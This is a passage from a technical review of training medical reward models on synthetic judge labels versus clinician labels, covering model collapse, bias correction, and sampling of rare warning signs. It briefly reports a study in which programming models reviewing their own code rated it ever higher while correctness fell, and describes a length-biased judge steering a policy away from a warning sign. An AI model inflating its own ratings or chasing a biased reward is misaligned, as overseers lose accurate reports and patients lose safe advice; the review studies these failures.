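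Part of that advantage comes from the design of the test. The test questions went through the same process as the training questions, so the reward model, unlike GPT-5, had been trained on this kind of rubric. The physicians also applied a written rubric, which probably explains their high agreement (weighted kappa of 0.88). The result is therefore stronger evidence about judging answers by stated rules than about whether the reward model would agree with a physician who read two answers and simply chose one.

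ProMedical also relabelled an existing set of medical pairs, UltraMedical, using several kinds of rubric, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. Accuracy was 80.5% with the original labels, 79.0% with rubrics in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards*, and 81.9% with ProMedical's own rubrics. This is close to the experiment needed to answer the clinical question, because only the labels changed, but every set of labels was synthetic. ProMedical did not train a version without the clinicians' corrections, so the effect of those corrections is unknown.

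### Clinicians' and synthetic labels for the same pairs

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained one reward model on clinicians' labels and another on synthetic labels for the same medical pairs. Several projects collected both kinds of judgment but used them for different purposes.

In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write clinical notes, first with feedback from Gemini Pro and then with physicians' preferences on notes for 147 conversations. In the first stage, the model mostly learned the right format. After one round of training on the physicians' preferences, two of the three physicians reported fewer invented details. Physicians may correct what AI feedback misses, or a second stage of training may simply help regardless of who supplies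 the labels.

In *MedGUIDE* (2025), six experts scored 500 exam questions on five clinical criteria, and a reward model trained on those scores rated the other 15,500. A group of language models rated the questions' general quality. Because the experts and the language models scored different things, their ratings cannot be compared.

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two experts checked 200 pairs from the paper's dataset of counselling replies. One agreed with the dataset's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%, and the experts agreed with each other on 87%. On a random sample of this kind, an expert's labels would probably have trained a similar reward model. But the researchers did not train a reward model on the experts' labels, and 200 pairs are too few to show whether experts would agree with the dataset's labels in rare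 cases, such as when a client hints at suicide.

Researchers could compare human and synthetic labels directly using ClinAlign's pairs, which physicians have already labelled. A model judge could label the same pairs for a few hundred dollars. Researchers could then train a reward model on each set of labels, use each reward model to train a copy of the same policy, and ask clinicians who had labelled none of the pairs to compare the answers without knowing their source. Another reward model, trained on a single physician's labels, would show whether the synthetic labels can replace one physician or the majority of three. With ordinary questions, distinguishing a 48% win rate from a tie would take about 2,400 comparisons, so the test would also need a separate set of questions where the right answer depends on a warning sign.

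## When repeated training on synthetic data causes collapse

A model judge that labels a set of pairs once passes on its existing mistakes. A more serious worry is model collapse, in which errors build up and rare cases disappear as each new model learns from the last one's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, made the idea widely known.

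"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, which produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset and generated its own, and so on for nine generations. Perplexity on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 115 to 34 after training on the real articles, then rose by 20 to 28 points after training on synthetic text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

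Even these models predicted real text much better than the untrained one did, so "collapse" here means a substantial loss of performance rather than total failure. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each round, performance fell only slightly. Their use of beam search to generate text may also have sped up the decline, because it looks for the most probable continuations and so leaves out unusual text even if the model has learned it.

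Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Early collapse is the greater concern for rare clinical presentations, because a model could lose what it learned about temporal arteritis while its average performance still looked normal.

### Why variety shrinks

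The simplest case is a normal distribution that someone fits repeatedly to its own samples. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define the next distribution. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so their average squared distance from it is too small:

expected new variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)

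After k rounds with n samples each, the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)^k, where σ² is the original variance. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

Most sequences of 100 rounds end with less than that, because a few unusually wide ones raise the average. In a typical sequence, only about 13% remains. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should judge collapse by single sequences rather than the average, since a developer trains only one sequence of models.

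The usual correction of dividing by n − 1 instead of n, where n is the number of samples per round, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A variance that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends at 99% of its starting value, so random ups and downs produce a gradual decline. Roughly n rounds are enough for a large drop in variance. The mean also drifts, and after 100 rounds of 100 samples it is typically about one original standard deviation from where it started.

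Rare categories can disappear much sooner. Suppose 1% of the cases a model generates are of one type, such as headaches with jaw pain on chewing, and developers draw 200 cases from it to train the next model. On average, two of the 200 will be of that type, but the probability of drawing none is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the next model learns only from those 200 cases, it will give the missing type a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back.

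If the type survives, the same risk applies in the next round. The probability of losing it is just over half after five rounds and about 70% after ten, according to a formula from Suresh and colleagues. With 2,000 cases per round, about 20 of them of this type, the probability after ten rounds is about 3%. The number of examples therefore matters more than the percentage. In a dataset of 50,000 questions, a presentation that appears only twice is at risk of this kind of loss, while one that makes up 1% of the questions is fairly safe.

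These calculations assume that the model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Limited capacity and imperfect training can make real models lose rare cases faster. But real models can also generalise from related cases, so a model with no examples of jaw pain in its latest training data may still retain information about arteritis from earlier training.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

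Both calculations discard the old data after each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compares this with keeping the original data and adding each new synthetic set to it. The paper uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from real labels, and each later model learns from labels its predecessors gave the same inputs. This setup is closer to preference labelling than the Wikipedia experiment is, because the models supply only the labels.

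With T examples per round, d features and label noise of variance σ², the error of the first model is:

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

After n rounds, the expected errors are:

- **Old data replaced:** c × n
- **Old data kept:** c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. After 100 rounds, it is 100c with replacement and 1.63c with accumulation. Under accumulation, the synthetic labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data at that point, so their noise adds c/i² to the squared error.

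The proof assumes that a linear model is correct, that the features are independent and have equal variance, and that every round adds the same number of examples, at least d + 2, with independent noise. Even under these favourable conditions, accumulation only limits the damage from synthetic labels. Leaving them out would be better, since no later model outperforms the first, which learned from real labels alone.

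The bound also depends on the noise averaging to zero, which is a poor assumption for a model judge with a systematic error. Suppose each synthetic round adds the same bias b. Extending Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula gives a total bias after n rounds of b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) when developers keep the old data. This is about 1.9b after ten rounds and 4.2b after 100, and it grows without limit. Replacing the old data each round would give 9b and 99b. Keeping the clinicians' original labels therefore slows the growth of a repeated bias but does not stop it.

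The researchers also tested accumulation on three kinds of generative model. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or improved when the originals were kept. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories.) Models that generate molecular structures also held steady with accumulation. For models that generate faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces still varied in major ways, such as by gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

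In the face experiment, glasses went missing from the generated images even though the original data was kept, so keeping old data does not guarantee that every detail survives. By analogy, a reward model trained on a dataset that keeps its original clinician labels could perform well on average but still miss a rare warning sign. The experiment is only suggestive, since generating an image differs from learning a reward.

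### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. These include any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance, invented data and the disappearance of rare cases.

Two groups of researchers interpreted the same result in opposite ways. An image generator trained partly on its own output had twice its original error by the fifth round of training, after which the error levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

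Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to avoid runaway error because developers keep old data and improve their filtering. They also calculate that, in a simple sampling model, the time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing a problem. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation paper. Their forecast is about training on web-scale text, where the original data is vast, whereas a medical preference dataset may contain only a handful of examples of a dangerous presentation.

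They expect some rare cases to disappear but do not know how many or how quickly. Losing rare cases is the definition of collapse that matters most for clinical judgment, and the limit on average error does not rule it out.

### Labelling a dataset once

Most of these results concern models trained on data that they or their predecessors generated. When developers instead use a model judge to label a fixed set of answer pairs, the reward model learns to imitate the judge's preferences, a form of distillation. This transfer happens once, and the judge does not learn from the reward model, so the judge's errors cannot grow from round to round.

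Rare cases also stay in the dataset. If 20 of 2,000 questions mention jaw pain on chewing, there are still 20 after the judge labels them. All 20 labels may be wrong, which would teach the reward model to ignore the sign, but this is a systematic error, not collapse. Developers can fix it by asking clinicians to relabel those 20 pairs.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks of models. In its analysis, a model collapses if it trains on data from unstable sources, but it can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all of that data comes from stable sources. It seems reasonable to treat a judge that developers never update as a stable source, though its labels may still be inaccurate.

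### A loop that could cause collapse

A medical training pipeline becomes a loop when its output affects the next round of labels. This could happen in five steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each question.
2. A judge built from the same model, or a close relative, chooses between them.
3. Developers train a new reward model on these choices alone.
4. They train the policy to earn higher rewards, starting from its current version.
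5. The new policy writes the next answers, and developers also use it to build the next judge.

Return to the judge that ignores the warning sign and prefers longer answers. It gave answers that heed the sign a reward 0.8 lower than those that don't, and one round of policy training with τ = 0.5 cut their share from 30% to 8%. If the same thing happens each round, and the KL penalty always measures distance from the latest policy, the decline continues:

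| Rounds of training | Answers that heed the sign | Pairs in which exactly one answer heeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

A reward model can learn to value the sign only from the pairs in the last column. After three rounds, clinicians who reviewed 1,000 pairs about such headaches would find about seven of these pairs. By then, having clinicians choose between the policy's answers would help little, so they would have to write better answers themselves.

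These figures are illustrative, not measured. The decline starts with the judge's bias rather than chance, but it also ends in the loss of a rare behaviour. Developers could easily weaken the loop by always measuring the KL penalty from the original model, which would keep the share at 8%. The problem would be worse if the policy also wrote the patients' questions, because whole presentations could then disappear by chance, as in the sample of 200.

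*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop closer to this one than the text experiments are. New real cases arrive each round, and each gets either a correct label or a label from the previous model. The learner keeps all the data but cannot tell which labels came from a model. The paper proves that the standard method, choosing the model that best fits all the labels, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic.

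As a rough explanation, assume each model learns the majority label for each type of case. Suppose the first set of clinician labels contains no cases of jaw pain, and the first model mislabels such cases. If 60% of later labels on these cases come from earlier models and 40% from clinicians, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. The next model learns the same mistake and repeats it when labeling data for the next round.

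Amin and colleagues also show that other learning methods can reach the right answer no matter how many labels are synthetic, as long as some labels are correct and computing time is unlimited. Medical developers have an easier problem because they can record who supplied each label and give clinicians' labels more weight. But the proof assumes that the non-synthetic labels contain no errors, whereas clinicians often disagree.

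### Checking synthetic data before reuse

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this filtering prevents collapse. In its setup, a verifier, which could be a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones.

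Filtering can help a great deal at first. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. Filtering helps because each decision to accept or reject an example adds information from the verifier.

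In the long run, however, the model moves towards what Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center", the verifier's own best estimate of the truth. They prove this for linear regression. A stricter filter changes how quickly the model gets there but not where it ends up.

Suppose the correct reward for heeding a warning sign is 3 and the verifier's estimate is 2. A reward model trained on a few clinician labels might start at 0.5, and filtered training would improve it by moving it towards 2. The same process would worsen a model trained on many clinician labels, which might start at 2.8. If the verifier has no information about the sign, its estimate is 0, and repeated training would eventually erase what the model learned from the clinicians. Applying the theorem to reward models is an inference. The proof also assumes that each round uses only new synthetic data, so keeping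 the clinicians' labels could weaken the effect.

A verifier that changes along with the model creates a further problem. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four programming models on their own code for five rounds. They compared retraining with no review, with fixed automatic checks such as whether the code compiles, and with review by the model itself. The table shows the share of problems that one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solved on two sets of Python exercises.

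| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| No review | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Code must compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Model reviews its own code | 12.2% | 7.1% |

All four models got worse under every kind of review. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model's ratings of its own code rose while the share of correct solutions fell. Song and colleagues prove that once a model rates all its usual outputs equally, reviewing them has no effect on training.

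The results only partly support the conclusion that stable training needs outside checks. Self-review did better than the outside checks on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and no outside check prevented the decline. The compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but the model lost most of its ability to solve problems. Because a check protects only the quality it tests, a medical filter that rejected invented citations and unsafe doses might let through thousands of sound answers about tension headaches and none about arteritis.

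Checking that answers are correct may not prevent collapse either. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own training questions, and a strong outside model checked and corrected the answers. Each round kept all the earlier data and restarted from the same base model. On school mathematics, Llama-3-8B still got worse at skills it was weak in, such as algebra and scheduling, while it improved at those it was already good at, such as problems about money.

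The likely cause is that models write more questions about what they already do well. Luo and colleagues reversed this tendency by finding each model's weak skills, asking for questions on those skills, and choosing questions to which the model gave several plausible answers. This raised Qwen-3-4B's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary method of generating questions.

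A medical model that wrote its own practice questions might likewise produce many about common headaches and few about arteritis, even if every answer were correct. Targeting weak skills could help, but only if developers can tell which skills are weak. A method that looks for disagreement among the model's answers would miss questions where the model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time, so someone would still need to know that the practice questions should cover jaw pain on chewing.

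### When several models train one another

Human selection of synthetic data seems safer than selection by a model, and earlier theory supports this for a single model that trains on its own output. If people repeatedly choose the answers they prefer, the model moves towards the answers with the highest reward. But it also loses variety, so an approach that only a minority of clinicians favour could disappear even when the selection works as intended.

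*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that the benefit of human curation is less certain when two models train on each other's output. Each model learns from a mixture of real data, synthetic data and synthetic data that people have selected. In the paper's calculations, having people select slightly more of one model's data affects that model directly, but it also changes the data that the other model learns from. The first model then trains on the other's changed output. This indirect effect can reduce the direct benefit or even outweigh it, which leaves the first model further from its users' preferences.

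For example, suppose one model answers patients and another writes realistic patient messages for training. Clinicians select short, clear answers from the first model. The second model learns from those conversations and begins to write tidier messages in which patients mention only the symptoms that the answers discuss. The first model then trains on fewer messages that mention jaw pain in passing, so it gets less practice at noticing it. This can happen even if the clinicians choose the better answer every time. The example is hypothetical but follows the mechanism in the theory.

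Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models settle into a stable state if every round includes a large enough share of real data, and that share depends on the models. The proof assumes mathematical conditions that large neural networks do not generally meet, although the researchers report similar results in experiments. Even in a stable state, both models may fail to recognise arteritis. For rare presentations, the kind of real data probably matters as much as the amount, because a large share of real conversations about ordinary headaches would stabilise training without teaching either model about dangerous headaches.

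## Combining a few clinician labels with many synthetic ones

Pooling both kinds of label in one dataset is the simplest approach, but it leaves most of the judge's bias in place. The earlier judge that favours length picks answer A only 40% of the time, while 80% of clinicians pick it. If a dataset has 500 clinician labels and 9,500 synthetic ones on such pairs, A is preferred in 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40%, or 42%, of the labels. The reward model then scores B higher by 0.32, only slightly less than the 0.41 it would have learned from the judge alone. Clinicians would have to supply more than a quarter of the labels for the reward model to score A higher, so each new batch of synthetic labels would increase the number of clinician labels needed.

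### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Developers can instead use the clinicians' labels to measure the judge's error. They have the judge label every pair, including the 500 that clinicians labelled. Suppose the judge picks A in 40% of the 9,500 other pairs and in 41% of the 500, while clinicians pick A in 80% of the 500. The judge's figure is 39 points too low on the 500, so the corrected estimate for the 9,500 is 40% + 39%, or 79%. This corresponds to a reward gap of 1.32 in A's favour, close to the true 1.39.

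Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction since the 1970s, and Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it for machine learning in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Xia and colleagues apply it to policy training in a method they call Debiased DPO:

corrected loss = L(synthetic labels, large set) − [L(synthetic labels, shared pairs) − L(clinician labels, shared pairs)]

L is the average training loss, and the shared pairs are those with both kinds of label. The difference in brackets estimates how much the loss changes when the judge's labels replace the clinicians'. Subtracting this difference leaves, on average, the loss that clinician labels would have given on the large set.

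Developers do not need to know what kind of bias the judge has, and correcting for a bias they merely assume can backfire. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges' bias towards length. The correction helped when length was unrelated to quality, but it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries in a set where people scored longer ones higher. If clinicians prefer a longer answer because it covers the warning signs, a blanket penalty on length would remove part of their judgment.

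### When the two sets contain different answers

The correction assumes that the shared pairs resemble the large set. They often don't, such as when clinicians labelled answers from last year's model and the judge labels answers from the current one. Suppose half the answers in the clinicians' set are short, compared with a fifth in the judge's set. The judge's length bias matters most when a short answer is paired with a long one. Such pairs make up 50% of the clinicians' set but only 32% of the judge's, so a simple average would overcorrect.

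Xia and colleagues therefore weight each shared pair by how much more likely its two answers are in the judge's set than in the clinicians'. A short answer has a ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and a long one has 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The weight of a pair is the product of its two ratios:

| Pair | Share of clinicians' set | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 25% | 0.16 | 4% |
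| One short, one long | 50% | 0.64 | 32% |
| Two long answers | 25% | 2.56 | 64% |

For real text nobody knows these ratios, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell which set a pair came from and calculated the weights from its predictions. In their summarisation experiment, the weights raised the win rate only from 74.0% to 74.6%, which is within the margin of error. Weighting also cannot help with kinds of answers the clinicians never saw. Giving clinicians a random sample of the pairs that the judge labels is a simpler approach that avoids the problem.

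### How many clinician labels a judge is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know how often clinicians prefer a new policy's answers to the old one's, and the true rate is 50%. The developer has 500 clinician labels and unlimited synthetic ones. The judge agrees with the clinicians 80% of the time and errs equally often in each direction.

A yes-or-no label with a 50% rate has a variance of 0.25. After the correction, the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the clinician's label and the judge's, which is 0 on 80% of pairs and 1 or −1 on the rest, for a variance of 0.20. The 500 labels are now worth 500 × 0.25/0.20, or 625. Developers can do better by subtracting only a fraction of the judge's label. The best fraction here equals the correlation between the two labels, ρ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the gain is:

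1 / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6, this factor is 1.56, so the 500 labels are worth about 780. If the judge agrees 90% of the time, ρ is 0.8 and they are worth about 1,390. If it agrees only 70% of the time, subtracting its whole label makes them worth about 420, while subtracting the best fraction of it makes them worth about 595.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat this gain when clinicians label a random sample. They also show that the gain is at most a factor of two if the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. That limit does not apply to the figure of 1,390, because the judge agrees 90% of the time and the policy succeeds 50% of the time.

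Safety checks are more likely to fall under the limit. Suppose clinicians call 90% of a policy's answers safe, and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time, again with errors balanced in both directions. The correlation is only 0.44, so 500 clinician labels are worth about 620. When the judge and clinicians agree only because one verdict is common, as was largely the case for the dogs' eyes, the judge's labels add nothing.

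In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found possible gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. When GPT-4 judged a test of chat answers, where it agreed with experts about 85% of the time, the gain stayed below two for every model. They note that earlier applications of the correction rarely added more than 50% to the effective number of labels. Both judges and the policies they evaluate have since improved, and the limit depends on how the two compare. A medical judge could still do better where checking an answer is easier than producing one, for instance if it has the guideline that gives the correct dose.

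Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, reverses the calculation to find how many expert ratings a study needs. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in the experts' ratings, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 model ratings give the same precision as 200 expert ratings alone. Adding more model ratings would barely reduce the number of expert ratings needed, because that precision requires at least 60 of them (30% of 200).

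### Training with corrected labels

Xia and colleagues tested Debiased DPO on film reviews, summaries and general conversation. A fifth of the pairs had clean labels. A deliberately biased judge labelled the rest, favouring the first answer, the longer answer or its own style, depending on the task. The baseline was ordinary DPO trained on the pooled labels. The table shows how often the source of the clean labels preferred the trained policy's answer to a comparison answer.

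| Task | Judge's agreement with clean labels | Pooled labels | Debiased DPO | Clean labels only, on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 63% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 63% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Conversation | 67% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on fully clean ones. When a model not used in training judged the answers, the correction beat pooling by 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 points on conversation, though the conversation gain could be chance. On summaries, Debiased DPO with clean labels for 10% of the pairs did about as well as pooling with clean labels for 30%.

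A sentiment model supplied the clean labels for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on the other tasks, so none of the clean labels in these experiments came directly from people. The main comparison also lacks a policy trained on only the fifth of the data with clean labels. That baseline matters because the judges agreed with the clean labels only 63% to 67% of the time. In the simple case of a 50% preference rate, subtracting such a judge's whole label gives a less precise estimate than using the clean labels alone.

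Frankel and colleagues include that baseline in their tests of ABC-Align, which deliberately leaves some of the bias in place. A fully unbiased correction depends on the clinicians' labels, so it is noisy when there are few of them. ABC-Align applies only a share of the correction:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the judge's average bias, n is the number of clinician labels, and S is the part of those labels' variance that the judge's labels cannot predict. When a is 1, the bias is fully corrected, and when a is 0, it is left unchanged. With B = 0.2, S = 1 and 25 clinician labels, a is 0.5. The expected squared error is then 0.02, compared with 0.04 for either full correction or none. With 500 clinician labels, a rises to 0.95. Developers do not know B or S in advance, so the method estimates suitable settings during training.

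In the most relevant test, a reward model was trained on general preference data, with humans labeling 5% of the pairs and smaller reward models labeling the rest. The table shows the share of held-out human choices that each version predicted correctly. PP-SSL is an earlier method that always applies the full correction.

| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
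|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained judge) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling helped with the two better judges and hurt with the others. ABC-Align performed best in every row. In the last row, it raised accuracy by five points, even though a judge that agrees with people half the time should add nothing to the human labels. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from other effects on training, such as less overfitting to the small human-labelled set. In most of the other experiments, the researchers simulated the judge by flipping correct labels at random, which is an easy test because random flips leave the ranking of answers intact.

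The tasks were general preferences and school mathematics, so neither method has been tested on clinical labels. ABC-Align's formula may also work poorly in medicine because it uses the judge's average bias. Suppose the bias is 1 on the 4% of pairs that depend on a warning sign and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 0.04, and with 25 clinician labels *a* falls to about 0.04. The method would leave the judge's labels almost uncorrected on the pairs where they are wrong.

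Developers can also use a few expert scores to improve the judge itself, as Buckley and colleagues did with PrecepTron. Developers would still need new clinician labels to measure any remaining bias.

### Random samples and rare cases

To estimate the judge's average bias, clinicians should label a random sample, but a random sample contains few rare cases. If the preference depends on a warning sign in 400 of 10,000 pairs, a sample of 500 will include about 20 of those pairs. Suppose again that the judge agrees with clinicians on half of these pairs and on 90% of the others. With only 20 pairs, the estimate of the 50% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

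Developers could instead draw 250 pairs from the 400 and 250 from the other 9,600. The margin for the warning-sign pairs shrinks to about six points. However, the judge now disagrees with clinicians on 125 + 25 of the 500 pairs, or 30%, because the sample is full of hard cases. To undo the selection, developers weight each pair by the number of pairs it stands for. Each warning-sign pair counts for 400/250, or 1.6, and each of the others for 9,600/250, or 38.4:

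(125 × 1.6 + 25 × 38.4) / 10,000 = 11.6%

This is the true rate of disagreement. The overall figure is slightly less precise as a result, with a margin of about 3.6 points instead of 2.8. The corrected loss needs the same weights, because the extra warning-sign pairs would otherwise distort the average correction.

Kim's design relies on the same principle. The investigator sets each item's chance of expert review, so the weights are known exactly, and the final estimate is valid even if the judge predicts the experts badly. Kim also recommends more expert review where the judge is less predictive. In one example, the judge's ratings explain 80% of the variance for half the items and 30% for the other half. The best split uses 94 expert ratings, 33 on the first half and 61 on the second. By the same formula, an even split would need about 101. The saving is small, so the better reason to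 oversample dangerous cases is to learn how the judge handles them.

A search for jaw pain, or a model that flags possible emergencies, can find most of those cases, but neither will find a danger that nobody thought to look for, so every pair needs some chance of being selected for clinician labeling.

Developers who only want to check a judge can also choose varied examples for experts to rate. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, compared seven ways of choosing these examples, with clinical text as a motivating case. The best method estimated the intraclass correlation (ICC) between judge and experts up to 41% more precisely than random sampling.

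### Why disagreements are not enough

A common shortcut is to run several judges and send clinicians only the pairs on which the judges disagree. This finds mistakes quickly but makes them look more common than they are, as in the physicians' review of MedCalc-Bench, which concentrated on the cases where two sets of labels differed most. Clinicians also never see the pairs on which the judges agree, so weighting the reviewed pairs cannot correct for mistakes in the rest.

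If five judges all favour length and overlook jaw pain, they all pick answer B, and a clinician who reviews only disagreements doesn't see the pair. In Kohli's study of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When there are only two answers, judges who are all wrong have all picked the same one, so a review of disagreements would miss every such case.

Clinicians should therefore also review a random sample of the pairs on which all the judges agree. If the judges share a mistake on 5% of these pairs, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one such mistake. If they share it on 0.5%, clinicians need to review about 600 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing one, and oversampling suspected emergencies becomes more efficient than random sampling.

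### Routing pairs to clinicians or judges

Routing methods select the pairs that need a human label and have a model label the rest. *Trust or Escalate* uses the model judge's confidence to decide when to accept its preference, and aims to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. But a guarantee of 90% agreement could hold even if the judge were confidently wrong about every case of jaw pain, provided such cases were rare. Dorner and colleagues write that letting a judge abstain can also distort comparisons between models if it abstains more often on one model's answers.

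*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error by comparing its predictions with those of other models. Suppose the judge gives a 90% chance that a clinician prefers answer B, while three reference models average 30%. If the reference models are right, the judge's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57, so the pair is a good candidate for a human label. If the reference models also average 90%, the estimate falls to 0.09 and the pair probably keeps the judge's label. Like a review of disagreements, the method therefore misses mistakes that all the models share, because the judge's label looks reliable when the models agree.

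Using AI labels alone made predictions of different users' preferences less accurate. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the lost accuracy. The users were invented personas with synthetic preferences, so their "human" labels were correct by definition. The result therefore shows that the allocation works with labels more dependable than clinicians'.

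Developers can also divide a budget between thorough and quick expert work. A specialist might spend 20 minutes working out the right answer to a case, or one minute saying which of two AI answers is closer to it. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most efficient split. Quick comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. Some thorough labels are always necessary, because otherwise the estimate can settle on the wrong value however many comparisons there are. The researchers tested this on politeness ratings of online requests and derived the quick comparisons from existing human scores, so the study does not show how accurate a clinician's one-minute comparison would be.

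### Whose judgment the labels represent

All these corrections treat the clinicians' labels as the truth. If the clinicians skim long answers when labeling, the corrected reward will reproduce the resulting errors.

The choice of clinicians affects the reward model even when they all label carefully. Suppose 60% of family doctors and 95% of neurologists prefer answer A. If nine in ten raters are family doctors, A gets 63.5% of the votes and the reward gap is 0.55. With equal numbers of each, A gets 77.5% and the gap is 1.24. Statistical methods cannot determine which mix is right. A developer might reasonably give neurologists more weight on warning signs and family doctors more weight on whether a patient will understand the advice.

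Ding and colleagues prove that allocating human labels to maximise average accuracy can leave one group's preferences poorly represented, even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. Their method lets developers give chosen groups more weight and prioritise people whose preferences the AI labels predict badly. With clinicians, this would mean collecting more labels from a specialty whose choices the AI judge often gets wrong, even if few clinicians on the panel belong to it.

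Developers also have to decide whether to keep each clinician's rating or only the majority vote. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that standard reward modelling treats a label as one random draw from the preferences of a whole population. A majority vote breaks this assumption. If 80% of clinicians prefer A, training on individual labels gives a reward gap of 1.39. The majority of three clinicians favours A 89.6% of the time, so training on majority votes gives a gap of 2.15. With τ = 0.5, policy training would then multiply the odds of A by 74 instead of 16. The larger gap may be what a developer wants when the minority is mistaken, but it overstates agreement when clinicians differ only in taste.

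Collecting three ratings per pair is also an inefficient way to measure an average. If two clinicians' choices have a correlation of about 0.4, as ClinAlign's unanimity rate implies, three ratings on each of 500 pairs measure the average about as precisely as single ratings on 830 pairs. With the same 1,500 ratings, clinicians could have covered 1,500 pairs. Some pairs still need repeated ratings, because single ratings cannot show whether clinicians are split on a particular answer.

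Keeping each rating, with the rater's specialty and a short reason, lets developers compute a majority later without losing a lone dissent. If three physicians approve the advice to see a dentist and the fourth writes "possible arteritis", a developer can send that pair to a specialist and look for others like it.
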